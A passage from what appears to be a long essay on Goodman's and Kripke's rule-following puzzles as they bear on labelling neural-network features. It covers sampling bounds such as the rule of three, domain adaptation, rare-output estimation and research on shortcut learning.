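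By this standard "harm" easily beats harm*, which is a good reason to test "harm" first. But entrenchment records human habits, while the network's feature came from training that adjusted weights to predict text. People wrote that text, so a model that didn't capture how they use "harm" would predict their sentences badly. This makes a rough match likely for common concepts, but it gives less assurance about unusual texts, where the training data contain few uses of the word.

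**Simplicity.** A preference for simple hypotheses favors harm over harm* only relative to a language, because the length of a definition depends on the language it is stated in. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before $t$, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" contrived.

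Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that any theory, however complicated, can be written as a single law by defining a quantity $\Xi$ that is zero exactly when all the theory's assumptions hold. The law is then $\Xi = 0$. Counting assumptions is therefore useless as a measure of simplicity until we fix the vocabulary.

A network layer's vocabulary is what the earlier layers have computed, and which concepts are simple for the layer depends on that vocabulary. If the earlier layers provide one direction for lethal doses and another for weapons, a later feature can combine the two with little computation. Judging whether a text would help someone hurt people may take many more steps. A concept close to harm* could therefore be simpler for the network than harm.

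Computational complexity theory limits the damage. For any two general-purpose programming languages $P$ and $Q$ there is a constant $c$ such that the shortest descriptions of any object $x$ satisfy

$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c$$

Here $K_P(x)$ is the length of the shortest program in $P$ that outputs $x$, and $K_Q(x)$ is the same for $Q$. The constant is the length of a translator from one language to the other. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and reuse it, so the constant stays fixed as learning problems grow. On large enough problems, the choice between "green" and "grue" as basic words hardly matters.

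This is a good reply to the claim that simplicity is wholly arbitrary, but we can't use it to choose between harm and harm*. Their definitions differ by one short clause about lethal doses, and a translator between English and a network's activations could be much longer. The guarantee also requires the two languages to have equal expressive power. If one allows only shallow nesting, for example, some descriptions in it can be exponentially longer than in the other. A network with a fixed number of layers may be limited in a similar way.

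**Natural properties.** A third reply is that the difference lies in the world. As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* outlines it, induction is reliable only for properties that are in some sense natural, and grue isn't one. David Lewis gave the best-known account, in which a small set of properties explains the real similarities among things, and he used it against quus as well as grue. W. V. Quine gave an evolutionary explanation of why people tend to notice such properties. As Buckner (2020) summarises it in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

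Both ideas work better for colours than for harm. Whether a text is harmful depends on human interests and on who is likely to read it, while naming a lethal dose is a fairly clear-cut property of the text, so a ranking by naturalness might well put harm* above harm. Quine's explanation also doesn't cover networks, which have a different history. Buckner thinks the odd errors of image classifiers suggest that networks may rely on useful properties that people can't perceive. Some alignment researchers still expect capable learners to converge on the same "natural abstractions", which is an empirical claim.

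Scorzato's solution is to define simplicity and measurement together. A theory must state which quantities it takes to be directly measurable. A real measurement gives a central value with an error bar, which covers a range without gaps, and in general nobody can measure $\Xi$ that way. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they predict the same measurements with the same precision. This excludes the $\Xi = 0$ formulation. The complexity of a theory is the length of its shortest remaining formulation.

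If this works, it explains why scientists may reject grue without appealing to taste. But it does not give someone who relies on a harm detector the assurance they need that the label will hold on the next text. Scorzato says that a solution to Goodman's riddle should capture which theories scientists accept, and that asking it to show which are likely to succeed in future would reopen Hume's problem. The criterion also does not obviously favour harm over harm*, since a lethal dose is easier to measure than harm.

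Together, the replies count against nearly all of the million-odd candidates, which are arbitrary lists of texts and so implausible in any reasonable language. The few remaining rivals might be as natural for a network as the label, or more so. Examples are "names a lethal dose", "mentions a weapon" and "sounds like a request that a model should refuse". The third premise is therefore false as a claim about every conceivable extension but often true of these few rivals, which a researcher can write down and test.

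### What the weights determine

Once a network's weights and a feature's threshold are fixed, arithmetic determines whether the feature fires on any given input, including texts that nobody has written yet. The feature's extension $F$ is therefore determinate, even if a speaker's meaning is not. The researcher can find out whether the feature fires on the pesticide sheet by running the model on it and reading the activation.

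Kripke considered a similar answer for people, that your dispositions to answer when asked settle what you mean by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his objections, which are about finitude, systematic error and normativity. People have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. They are disposed to make certain mistakes, which a purely dispositional account would count as part of the meaning. And what you would answer is not the same as what you ought to answer.

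The objection about finitude is weak when applied to a network, because the model has a maximum input length and its weights determine the feature's activation on every input up to that length. The other two objections still apply, because a complete table of the feature's activations would not show which activations, if any, were mistakes.

In a procedure from learning theory for investigating $F$, a researcher assumes that the feature matches its label, checks inputs one at a time, and gives up the assumption at the first mismatch. She changes her mind at most once and is right in the end. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, object that the procedure assumes a term keeps the same meaning as the domain grows, which is what the sceptic disputes. That objection is much weaker for a network with frozen weights,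 since the feature can't change between checks. The practical difficulty is that a researcher who has seen no mismatch after 400 texts still doesn't know whether the next text will be the first.

### Error or a different concept

Suppose she runs the pesticide sheet and the feature $F$ fires. She still has to decide how to describe $F$. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) gives the example of a person who adds without carrying and so answers 75 when asked for 28 + 57. The answers alone don't show whether this person is adding and making a mistake or correctly following a rule that isn't addition. We could point out the error and see whether the person accepts the correction, but a feature can't accept or reject a correction.

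Jerry Fodor called the general version of this the disjunction problem. Suppose a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause my HORSE symbol, but so do cows on a dark night. The symbol should then mean "horse or cow on a dark night", so I make no mistake when I apply it to such a cow. Similarly, a feature that fires on harmful texts and on data sheets is either a harm feature with false alarms or a perfect detector of "harmful or names a lethal dose".

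Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol means whatever caused it during the learning period, so later uses can be mistakes. This resembles the assumption that a feature means whatever it matched in the examples used to label it. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night would also have caused the symbol during the learning period if one had come along. Likewise, the data sheet would have activated the feature if the researcher had included it among her 400 texts.

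Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Cows cause HORSE only because horses do, while horses would still cause HORSE even if cows never did. To test this in a network, a researcher could alter the model so that harmful texts no longer activate the feature, then check whether data sheets still do. If they do, the feature's response to lethal doses doesn't depend on its response to harmful texts, and looks like part of the concept. The result might depend on how the researcher alters the model, though, and there are usually many ways to do it.

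The two descriptions also make different predictions, which gives a more practical way to separate them. If $F$ detects "harmful or names a lethal dose", it should also fire on veterinary leaflets, coroners' reports and toxicology exams. If it detects harm imperfectly, its false alarms should be more scattered. Testing $F$ on those texts shows which description summarizes it better.

Running the network can't show whether firing on a data sheet is a mistake, because that again depends on what the researcher wanted the feature to detect. A poison-control service looking for every text that mentions a lethal dose would want the feature to fire there.

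### An evaluation built on Kripke's challenge

In October 2026 Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's puzzle into a set of tests for language models. They argue that a good score on a benchmark, even one with unfamiliar inputs, only adds examples to a finite record. Their tests therefore hold a rule fixed and make its inputs longer or larger to see whether the model still follows it.

The experiment closest to quus trained small models on addition with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer ones. The table gives the share of sums the models got exactly right.

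| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

The models' answers matched addition over the range they were trained on but departed from it almost as soon as the numbers got longer. The last two rows are the most informative for Goodman's problem. The extra information identified which digits belong in the same column, but not how to carry. Both versions of Qwen3-0.6B were trained on sums of the same lengths, yet they generalized very differently because of a bias built into the model, not because of the examples.

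Barman and colleagues gave another copy of Llama-3.2-1B additional training on the structure of numbers. A linear probe could then read the last digit of a sum from its activations with 85% accuracy, up from 13% in the plain version. The model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. The probe was tested on numbers up to 999, so its accuracy is no evidence that the feature exists for longer numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't fully separate representing long numbers from applying the procedure to them.

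The remaining tests used ten open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one test, a model read a school maths problem, wrote the solution as a formula, and then applied its formula to a new problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. With numbers in the trillions, the formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

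Large numbers are also hard to calculate with, even for someone who knows the rule. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the trillion-scale quantities directly, without asking it to use its formula, it scored 45.3%, so most of the drop seems to come from the arithmetic. The Qwen models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the models had learned a different rule.

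The test of step-by-step addition is harder to explain away. The prompt gave the models an explicit procedure and instructions to write down every intermediate state. On five-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 cases. Across all lengths, its written carry digit was right 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Something other than the written procedure produced that answer, and anyone checking only final answers would have concluded that the model followed the rule.

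Tests like these depend on knowing the right answer for inputs of any size. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because the correct extension of each rule is specified independently of any model. Nobody has such a specification for "harm". Kripke's answer to the sceptic was that a use is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers, and that process continues as new cases arise. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark is a fixed record of such judgments. A researcher has to ask people again to find out whether "harm" applies to a new kind of text.

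## What a test sample guarantees, and for which inputs

Asking people about a few hundred randomly sampled texts can put an upper limit on how often a feature's label is wrong across the population the texts came from. The limit holds whichever inputs the feature responds to, so a researcher doesn't need a view on which concepts are simple or natural.

### The rule of three

Suppose a feature and its label disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a large collection of texts. A researcher draws $n$ texts independently and at random, has people judge whether the label applies to each, and finds no disagreement. The chance of this is

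$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 1%, the chance of 300 matches in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it smaller still. So 300 tests without a failure rule out error rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, setting $e^{-\varepsilon n} = 0.05$ gives the limit

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

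Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule doesn't refute the argument from grue and quus. It guarantees that a label with an error rate of 1% or more fails the test at least 95% of the time, but the chance that a label that passed is good also depends on what share of the labels were bad to begin with. Suppose that of 1,000 labels, 10 are perfect and 990 are wrong on exactly 1% of texts. About 49 of the 990 will pass by luck, so about five in six of the labels that pass are faulty.

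The researcher with the "harm" pattern tested 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts. If she drew each group at random from a platform's texts, she can conclude that the feature misses at most 1.5% of the harmful texts there and raises false alarms on at most 1.5% of the harmless ones. But if only one text in 1,000 on the platform is harmful, the feature could raise about 15 false alarms for every harmful text it catches.

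### Rare inputs and rare concepts

Suppose pesticide safety data sheets make up 1 in 100,000 of the texts she samples from. The chance that 300 random texts include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{300} \approx 0.3\%$$

About 99.7% of the time, the sample contains no data sheets, so a label that fails on every data sheet scores as well as one that never does. The "2000 and 2001" label kept its perfect score for the same reason. The 1% limit on the error rate is still correct, because failures on data sheets add only 0.001 percentage points. It would take about 300,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one data sheet, but a service that handles ten million such texts a day would receive about 100 of them.

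If she thinks of data sheets in advance, she can collect 300 of them at random and get a 1% limit for data sheets alone. This works only for kinds of text she can name. A random sample of all the text also covers kinds she hasn't thought of, but only in proportion to how common they are.

A feature's misses can also go undetected in a random sample when the concept is rare. If a label applies to one text in 1,000, a feature that never fires agrees with it on 99.9% of texts, and on all 300 texts in a random sample 74% of the time. To put an upper limit on the rate of misses, the tester has to count only the texts to which the label applies.

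### Choosing a label from a list

Most labelling procedures compare many candidate labels and keep the one that fits best, which favours labels that fit the sample by luck. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025), Yan, Oikarinen and Weng derived guarantees that account for this. They observed that labelling is roughly machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a concept that matches part of a network, whereas training searches for a network that matches a concept. They could therefore adapt existing theory about how well performance on a sample carries over to new data.

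Let $\hat A$ be the share of $n$ sampled inputs on which a neuron and a candidate label agree, and let $A$ be the same share in the whole population. For a list of $|C|$ candidates, their bound is

$$|\hat A - A| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The margin of error holds for every candidate label at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta$ = 5%, 300 inputs determine each label's accuracy to within 13 percentage points, and 10,000 inputs determine it to within 2.3. With 100,000 candidates, the margin for 10,000 inputs rises only to 2.8 points. The chosen label's accuracy falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the margin.

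The bound is much looser for misses of a rare concept, because $n$ then counts only the inputs to which the concept applies. If the concept applies to 10 of the 10,000 inputs, $n$ is 10, and the miss rate is uncertain by 43 percentage points even for a single candidate.

Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that fires on 5% of inputs and a concept present in 0.1% to see how much data different scores need before they settle. Accuracy needed the least, while the AUROC and the miss rate needed far more. But accuracy isn't very informative here. The neuron and the concept agree on 95% of inputs, mostly because the neuron is silent and the concept is absent, but only 1.8% of the neuron's firings are on the concept.

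Yan and colleagues also tested whether a neuron would get the same label from a different sample. They built 100 new datasets by drawing inputs from the original with replacement (bootstrapping) and labelled the neuron on each. They then collected the most frequent labels until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs, which gave a set of plausible labels instead of a single label.

The table shows how often the most common label came up and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, averaged over neurons in three image classifiers. NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect are methods for matching neurons to concepts.

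| Classifier | NetDissect: top label | NetDissect: labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the population of interest, that the right concept is on the list, and that it fits better than every other candidate by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same inputs.

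Bootstrapping can't add a kind of input that the original dataset lacks. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect lung opacity but really responds to the markings of one hospital. If every image with opacity in the dataset came from that hospital, all 100 bootstrap runs could return "lung opacity".

### Scoring a label over the whole range of activations

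People who check labels usually see only a neuron's strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 images in a dataset. Having people annotate every image would cost about $600 per neuron-label pair. A small random sample is cheaper but would often contain no example of a rare concept.

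They used importance sampling, which means drawing informative inputs more often and then correcting for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing image $x$ at random and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new scheme, then for any quantity $h$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

An image picked four times as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts a quarter as much. The best scheme picks images in proportion to their contribution to the correlation. That contribution depends on annotations that had not yet been collected, so the researchers estimated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They drew 20% of the images uniformly at random, so every image had some chance of selection and no weight $p/q$ exceeded 5.

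This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The gain depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. With 180 images per neuron, the average relative error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but was still 27% for those it could barely detect.

The human raters also erred about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 1 of 1,000 images, a single rater would wrongly report it in about 230 of the other 999. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings of each image with a prior estimate from SigLIP, assuming that all raters err at the same rate on all images. This cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of three.

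Together the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons in two image classifiers. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, and its labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with them. It beat two methods that use language models to write the labels.

Importance sampling changes which images people look at, but the result still describes the original 50,000 images. Kinds of images missing from that set can't be selected, so they don't affect the score.

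### Carrying a result to other inputs

The same reweighting can, in principle, carry a result from the texts a researcher tested to the texts a detector will meet in use. Let $p_S$ be the probabilities of texts in the sampled population and $p_T$ those in the target population. Write $\mathrm{err}(x)$ for 1 if the feature and the label disagree on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_T = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathrm{err}(x)\right] \le B \cdot \mathrm{err}_S$$

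The density ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is how many times more common a text $x$ is in the target population than in the sampled one, and $B$ is its largest value. If $B$ is 3, a 1% limit becomes a 3% limit, which may be good enough.

Suppose an agricultural company uses the harm detector and half of its texts are pesticide data sheets. Data sheets were 1 in 100,000 of the sampled texts, so the density ratio is 50,000 and the formula gives no useful limit. The detector could be wrong on half of the company's texts without violating the original 1% limit. If the sampled population contained no data sheets, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be unbounded.

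Researchers also rarely know the ratio. Nobody can write down the probability of each text on a platform, and an estimate from a few hundred texts would miss the rare kinds that matter most. Someone trying to fool the detector can make the ratio as large as they like by sending the same text repeatedly.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard inequality for this situation, known as domain adaptation, which avoids the density ratio. Let $H$ be a class of detectors that includes the feature $f$, such as all linear probes on one layer. Then

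$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) \le \mathrm{err}_S(f) + \max_{g,g' \in H}\bigl|P_S(g \ne g') - P_T(g \ne g')\bigr| + \min_{g \in H}\bigl[\mathrm{err}_S(g) + \mathrm{err}_T(g)\bigr]$$

The first term on the right-hand side is the feature's error on the sampled population, which random testing can bound. The maximum measures the difference between the two populations as the largest change in how often a pair of detectors in $H$ disagree. The minimum is the lowest combined error that a single detector in $H$ achieves on the two populations.

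The proof compares $f$ with that best detector. On the target population, $f$ is wrong only where the best detector is wrong or the two disagree. They can't disagree much more often there than on the sampled population unless the maximum is large.

If $H$ contains detectors for the rival concepts harm and harm*, the maximum is at least about 0.5, because the two detectors almost never disagree on the sampled texts but disagree on half of the company's texts. Estimating the maximum for linear probes takes a lot of data. With 4,096 activations and a few hundred texts from each population, some pair of probes will agree on every sampled text and disagree on every target text, unless the texts' activation vectors are specially aligned. The estimate will then be 1 even if both samples came from the same population.

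A researcher can make the maximum smaller by choosing a narrower class of detectors, but the best detector in that class may be worse. She also can't measure that detector's error on the target population unless people label target texts, and if she has those labels, she can test the feature against them directly.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They chose output tokens that small language models produce on random inputs with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

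Some of their methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients guiding the search for inputs that produce the token. Another method, which didn't need to find such inputs, split each recorded activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder. It then combined every such part with every remainder, as though the two varied independently. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

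In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their method starts with artificial activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It keeps the vectors closest to producing the token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept in each of 27 rounds, the estimate is about 7 in a billion. The method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token.

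A third approach uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes how to track the distribution of activations from layer to layer. The theory covers simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so it doesn't yet apply to trained language models.

These methods could probably estimate how often a feature fires, since firing is also an event defined on activations. Estimating how often the feature and its label disagree is harder because it requires a formal rule for when the label applies. Wu and Hilton suggest that a language model's judgment could serve as the rule for properties like "buggy code". A harm judge could be used the same way, but the estimate would then count disagreements with the judge, even where the judge is wrong.

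The judge also needs a text to read. Artificial activation vectors may not correspond to any text, so only the methods that search for real inputs apply directly. Those methods require the probability of each input, so the experiments used inputs made of independently chosen tokens. Wu and Hilton propose using text from a separate generative model instead.

They also suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet in use. The density ratio is then finite for every input, but it can be very large. If it reaches ten million, a researcher who wants to guarantee an error rate below 1% in use has to show that the rate on the wide distribution is below one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion random tests without a failure.

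## Shortcut learning: the earlier case of concepts that fit only familiar data

Before anyone used sparse autoencoders to label features, researchers had seen classifiers that did well on every ordinary test and then failed on inputs that people found easy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributed these failures to shortcuts, which are decision rules that perform well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail when conditions change. The "intended solution", the rule people wanted the network to learn, works in both cases.

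They demonstrated this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing because it had learned to classify by location. Rules based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would also have fitted the training pictures. As with green and grue, no test under the old conditions could have distinguished these rules.

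### Texture or shape

In the best-known case, four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied more on texture than on shape to recognise objects. Many researchers had assumed that such networks used shape, as people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, did so 22.1% of the time, and the three other networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

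The networks could do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 70% of the photographs. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A patch network trained and tested on the repainted images scored 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the category by shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict images.

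The label "texture" may itself have fitted only one kind of test image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture included fragments of outline. They instead weakened one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture. It kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people, when they destroyed local shapes by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the tiles. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

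That conclusion has weak points too. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing removed only about half of the texture, and they mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Both experiments still suggest that the older networks depended on small-scale detail more than people do. Better training reduces the difference. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

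### Word overlap

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, were using a crude rule of answering "yes" if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Of the training pairs it applied to, this rule gave the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261. About half of those 261 pairs had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with another crude rule about words like "not".

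The researchers built a test called HANS from sentence templates. Half of its 30,000 pairs break the overlap rule or a narrower version of it. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped like this. Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so the overlap rule probably didn't cause their mistakes.

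Other tests had found that the same BERT model could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably didn't fail because it couldn't process the grammar. MNLI contained little evidence that the distinction mattered for the task. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The added pairs did not fully solve the problem, however. In a further experiment, the researchers left some sentence types out of them. BERT then scored 0% on one omitted type, in which a passive sentence such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". Most of the remaining passive examples had the answer "no", so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that passive sentences imply nothing.

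### The hospital in the X-ray

There is a real precedent for the imagined neuron that Yan and colleagues use as a warning, which responds to one hospital's markings instead of lung disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

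The hospital alone predicts much of the label. If every X-ray with pneumonia is paired with every X-ray without it, then in nearly three-quarters of the pairs the one with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore gave an AUROC of 0.861 without using the images. The network's AUROC was much lower within each hospital (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH) than on the combined data.

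The network could also tell where an X-ray came from. A separate network trained to name the source was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark the left or right side, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in those rates. The overall rate was always 5%.

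| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC on Indiana X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar X-rays, and the wider the gap between its scores on those and on the Indiana X-rays. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, but the contrast between the two score columns is clear in every unbalanced set.

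### Why training arrives at a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples, whatever rule produces the right answers. When several rules give right answers, which one the network learns depends on how easy each is for it to learn. Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 review lists four influences on this: the architecture, the training data, the measure of error and the procedure for adjusting the weights. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, couldn't have used location to separate stars from moons. Under the usual measure of error, a network also learns little more once it has found one simple rule that works.

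D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In a structural failure, the unwanted cue improves the score on familiar data, so a researcher who selects models by test score will favour the shortcut. The hospital is such a cue, because a network that ignored it would do worse on the combined test. In an underspecified problem, many rules score equally well on familiar data, so the test score gives the researcher no basis for choosing among them.

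Models trained on the same data can score almost the same on familiar inputs and differ more on unfamiliar ones. Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary test were not reliably the best on distorted pictures.

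The same thing happened with ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed greatly on a fifth type.

Language models vary in this way too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentence pairs, and any two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of those pairs on average. On the HANS sentences with subject and object swapped, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the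 others came close to ignoring word order.

In an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger image model that had first trained on a much bigger collection failed less often on unfamiliar images, but its copies still differed in accuracy on them. The model was far more accurate on pixelated photographs, at 55.5%. On photographs with very low contrast, however, the standard deviation across its copies was 1.9 points, compared with about 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

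### Useful patterns that people can't see

In the cases so far, people could name the cue once they found it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers also rely on cues that people don't perceive. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to patterns that predict the label but are easy to disrupt.

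They define a pattern $f$ as any function that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two categories, coded as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a pattern is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, which means that the pattern correlates with the category. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an opponent may make to each image:

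$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. A useful, non-robust pattern satisfies the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards both kinds alike.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a new network on images that all looked mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a cat very slightly until an existing classifier called it a dog, and then labelled it "dog". In one version they chose each new category at random, so the visible content of the pictures was almost no help in predicting the new labels. The network still classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real dogs from other things.

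Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how real these patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they made one set of images that kept only the robust patterns and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one with category labels and three without. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could sort images using what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy after training on ordinary images.

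On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the robust images kept at least 0.791 of the accuracy under every kind of training, while the non-robust images kept as little as 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to training with labels. They made both sets of images from classifiers trained with labels, so this shared origin can't by itself explain why only the non-robust set transferred badly.

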